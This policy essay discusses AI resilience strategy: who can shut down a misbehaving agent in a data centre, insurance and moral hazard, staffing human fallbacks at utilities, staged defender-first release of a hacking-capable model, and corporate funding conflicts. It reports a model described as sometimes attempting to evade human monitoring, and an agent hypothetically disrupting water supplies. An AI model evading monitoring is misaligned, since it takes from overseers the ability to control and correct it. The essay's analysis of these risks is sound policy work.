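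Next, someone must have both the power and the ability to act. Firefighters can cut the electricity to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether a city could cut off a data centre because officials suspect that an AI agent inside it is disrupting the water supply. Jackson wants state and local governments to settle such questions in advance, and wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's system without stopping everyone else's. Otherwise, officials might have to choose between leaving a misbehaving agent running and cutting off hospital records stored in the same building. Exercises would show whether the people with legal authority can reach the people who know which machine to turn off. They mostly require staff time, so they are one of the cheaper parts of the strategy.

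Private insurers may be unable to cover very large losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was concern that insurers would stop covering terrorism because they couldn't estimate the risk. In 2002 Congress created a scheme in which the government shares very large losses. Jackson expects similar uncertainty about AI and recommends clear rules on liability and insurance.

If the public pays for the damage AI failures cause, developers and their customers have less reason to avoid it and could become careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. The expected harm in a year is the number of failures multiplied by the harm each one does. Preparation that halves the harm per failure therefore makes society worse off if it leads companies to take risks that more than double the number of failures. The effect depends on who benefits. A hospital's generator does nothing for the developer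 of a faulty model if the developer is liable for the patients' losses anyway. But a government that promises to cover everything above $100 million gives the developer a reason to ignore the worst cases.

Policy can limit this by making the developer pay the first part of any loss and a share of the rest, and by charging more to companies with poor records. These measures work badly for losses larger than the company's worth. A firm worth $10 billion faces the same penalty, bankruptcy, for $10 billion of damage as for $1 trillion. For dangers on that scale, the strategy has to include prevention, by limiting what companies may do before anything goes wrong.

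### What it costs to keep people in charge

Pendleton and colleagues warn that as AI displaces human labour, people will have fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They want action now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give a technical reason to keep people involved. AI systems that monitor infrastructure handle the kinds of uncertainty that appear in their data, but they struggle with crises in which one failure sets off another in ways their training did not cover. They propose "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system may act alone only within set limits. People would need enough practice before a crisis to be useful outside those limits.

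Suppose AI would let a waterworks cut its control room from 20 people to 5, but running the network by hand takes 10. Keeping 5 extra people at $150,000 each would cost $750,000 a year, or $1.50 for each of 500,000 customers. A rural waterworks with 5,000 customers that has to keep one extra operator would pay $30 per customer a year. Small utilities could share operators, but an attack on software they all use might leave them all needing those operators on the same day. Sharing staff would therefore protect them better against isolated breakdowns than against a national emergency.

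Jackson recommends keeping such fallbacks even though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain alongside the automated system. A government could check compliance by measuring how long staff take to restore the minimum supply without AI.

### Giving a new hacking model to defenders first

A resilience-first strategy would still restrict some models, at least for a while, to give defenders a head start. Published rules would set out who gets access and when it widens. For example, if a developer found that its new model could break into most common software, and forecasters expected open-weight models to match it in eight months, the developer could give defenders access first.

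| Time | Who can use the model | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The developer and government testers | Secure the weights, confirm the danger and set a date for wider release |
| Months 0–2 | Makers of widely used software, including systems that control pumps and power lines | Find and fix the flaws |
| Months 2–8 | Vetted security teams as well, including some that work for hospitals, schools and utilities | Install the fixes and disconnect what they can't fix |
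| After month 8 | Everyone, through the company's servers and with safeguards | Carry on finding and fixing flaws |

Software makers get the model first because one fix from them can protect millions of machines. Most hospitals need the fixes and someone to install them rather than the model itself, although a security team should also test how their systems fit together.

The value of the head start depends on that installation work. Suppose 10,000 essential organisations need the fixes, and 1,000 a month can install them on their own, or 1,500 a month with visiting teams. The last column of this table adds up the months each organisation remains exposed after the capability becomes widely available.

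| Policy | Exposed at month 8 | Total exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start only at month 8 | 10,000 | 70,000 organisation-months |
| Defenders start at once | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Defenders start at once, with visiting teams | 1,000 | About 330 |

By month 8 the teams will have protected an extra 3,000 organisations at a cost of $20,000 each, or $60 million in total. The last 1,000 would be exposed for up to three weeks, and those with a working manual fallback could disconnect from the internet for that time. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic in one respect, because attackers could use existing models to exploit the fixes before month 8.

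Giving more defenders access also gives attackers more ways to get in. If each partner has a 1% chance of letting an attacker use its account, the chance that at least one does is 39% with 50 partners and 99% with 500. The developer should therefore keep the model on its own servers, where it can watch for unusual use and close a stolen account.

The US government had no such timetable for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *The Harness Gap* (Mussington, 2026) describes how the model's release in April led Vice President JD Vance to arrange a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX in early May. By then about a month had passed, an eighth of the time available in this example. Anthropic had already organised Project Glasswing by itself. A published rule would also have given voters and companies outside the project something to appeal to.

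If defenders are late, the developer could hold the model back for longer, but this helps only until an open-weight equivalent exists. After that, keeping the better model from most defenders mainly hurts them. Developers who publish their weights can't release in stages. The strategy would call for them to wait until the date set for everyone else, but it would have little power over a developer in another country who refused.

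If society could not recover from a failure, test results rather than a set date should determine when restrictions on a model end. A model that could help someone start a much deadlier pandemic, for example, should stay restricted until tests show that society could contain the outbreak. If an open-weight model is about to gain the same capability, the government needs to restrict that model too, and the strategy has to rely on the treaties and controls that supporters of prevention want.

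If the model itself is untrustworthy, giving defenders early access would put it inside banks and power companies before anywhere else. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI announced its programme for defenders, it also introduced Astra, a model it described as its most capable yet and as sometimes attempting to evade human monitoring. A model like that would need to pass tests of its own behaviour before any utility gave it access to a control system.

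### Money promised and money paid

Real programmes cover parts of this strategy, but the largest sums are promises.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access to the company's cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships. It starts with US water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The commitment is largely a discount on OpenAI's own services, which may cost less to supply than their listed price. If supplying them cost 40% of that price, for example, $100 million of free access would cost OpenAI $40 million.

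The OpenAI Foundation, a separate body, gives its grants in cash. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, names four areas for its resilience programme: biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. When Zaremba wrote his essay, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. Only part of that money will strengthen society against failures, because making models safe is prevention. Zaremba doesn't say how large that part is.

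| Programme | Promised | Paid or done so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | More than $130 million in first grants | Part of the total below |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | More than $1 billion within a year, and later $25 billion for resilience and life sciences together | About $41 million in 2025, and hundreds of millions in eight months of 2026 |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for defenders | $1 billion, in discounts and support as well as partnerships | Launched in September 2026 |
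| White House accord | Safety teams and outside auditors at six companies | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| RAND and Carnegie papers | Advice, with no budget | Published in July and December 2026 |

The 2025 figure is from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The 2026 payments are from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based partly on a *New York Times* story. The report also says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over those eight months. The increase is rapid, but the sums cover medical research and other work as well as resilience.

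The White House accord, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments aimed mainly at prevention. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start before they have standards to check against. These measures may make failures rarer, but they won't fix infrastructure such as waterworks.

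### Who should pay, and who should decide

OpenAI sells some of the models that make these defences urgent, and it benefits when customers depend on its tools. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public. A utility that builds its security around discounted access may have to pay full price when the discount ends. If thousands of utilities rely on the same model, they will share its blind spots.

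The foundation has a different conflict of interest. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. If a strict new law reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose nearly $17 billion, more than 100 times its first resilience grants. It might still give good grants for clean air, where its interests don't conflict with the public's, but it is a less suitable funder for research into whether OpenAI should stop building more powerful models.

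The money is still useful and is arriving sooner than a new government programme might. The conflicts could be reduced if companies paid into an independently managed fund and utilities could spend their share on any supplier, or on mechanical valves. In August, OpenAI announced grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*). Independent organisations run the projects, but OpenAI chose which ones to fund.

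Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". A water customer who pays for new security because a company released a better hacking tool would see that as a disadvantage. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that limits on AI companies are "morally satisfying" because they put the burden on those who create the risk. A levy on developers, like the tax Nielsen suggests studying, would make developers pay for the same defences. If developers earned $100 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $1 billion a year, which equals OpenAI's whole commitment. The levy would miss foreign companies that give their models away, and it would raise prices for customers who do no harm.

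Jackson offers governments a more selfish reason to pay. RAND's paper compares AI competition to a sprint followed by a marathon, in which a country's net benefit is what remains after the cost of accidents. Suppose one country starts earning $100 billion a year from advanced AI and loses 40% of it to failures. A second country starts three years later but, being better prepared, loses only 10%. The first gains $60 billion a year and the second $90 billion, so the second's total gains catch up nine years after the first country started. But if the early lead let the first country improve its AI ever faster, or dominate the second, the second might never catch up. Jackson deliberately sets these extreme cases aside, and writes that the argument is not against prevention.

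Jackson also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed within a country. A country could have a net gain in this comparison while its AI companies benefited and its hospitals lost, so the objection about who bears the losses still applies.

Competition also gives countries little reason to share their defences with rivals or with poor countries that can offer nothing in return. Daybreak began in the United States, with plans to expand to partner countries. In September OpenAI offered access to Ukraine, whose national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. Ukraine is in great need, but it also has a digital ministry and experienced defenders who can use the tools. A country with neither would need trained people before access helped much, but attackers could use an open-weight model against its hospitals as soon as they could use it against anyone else's.
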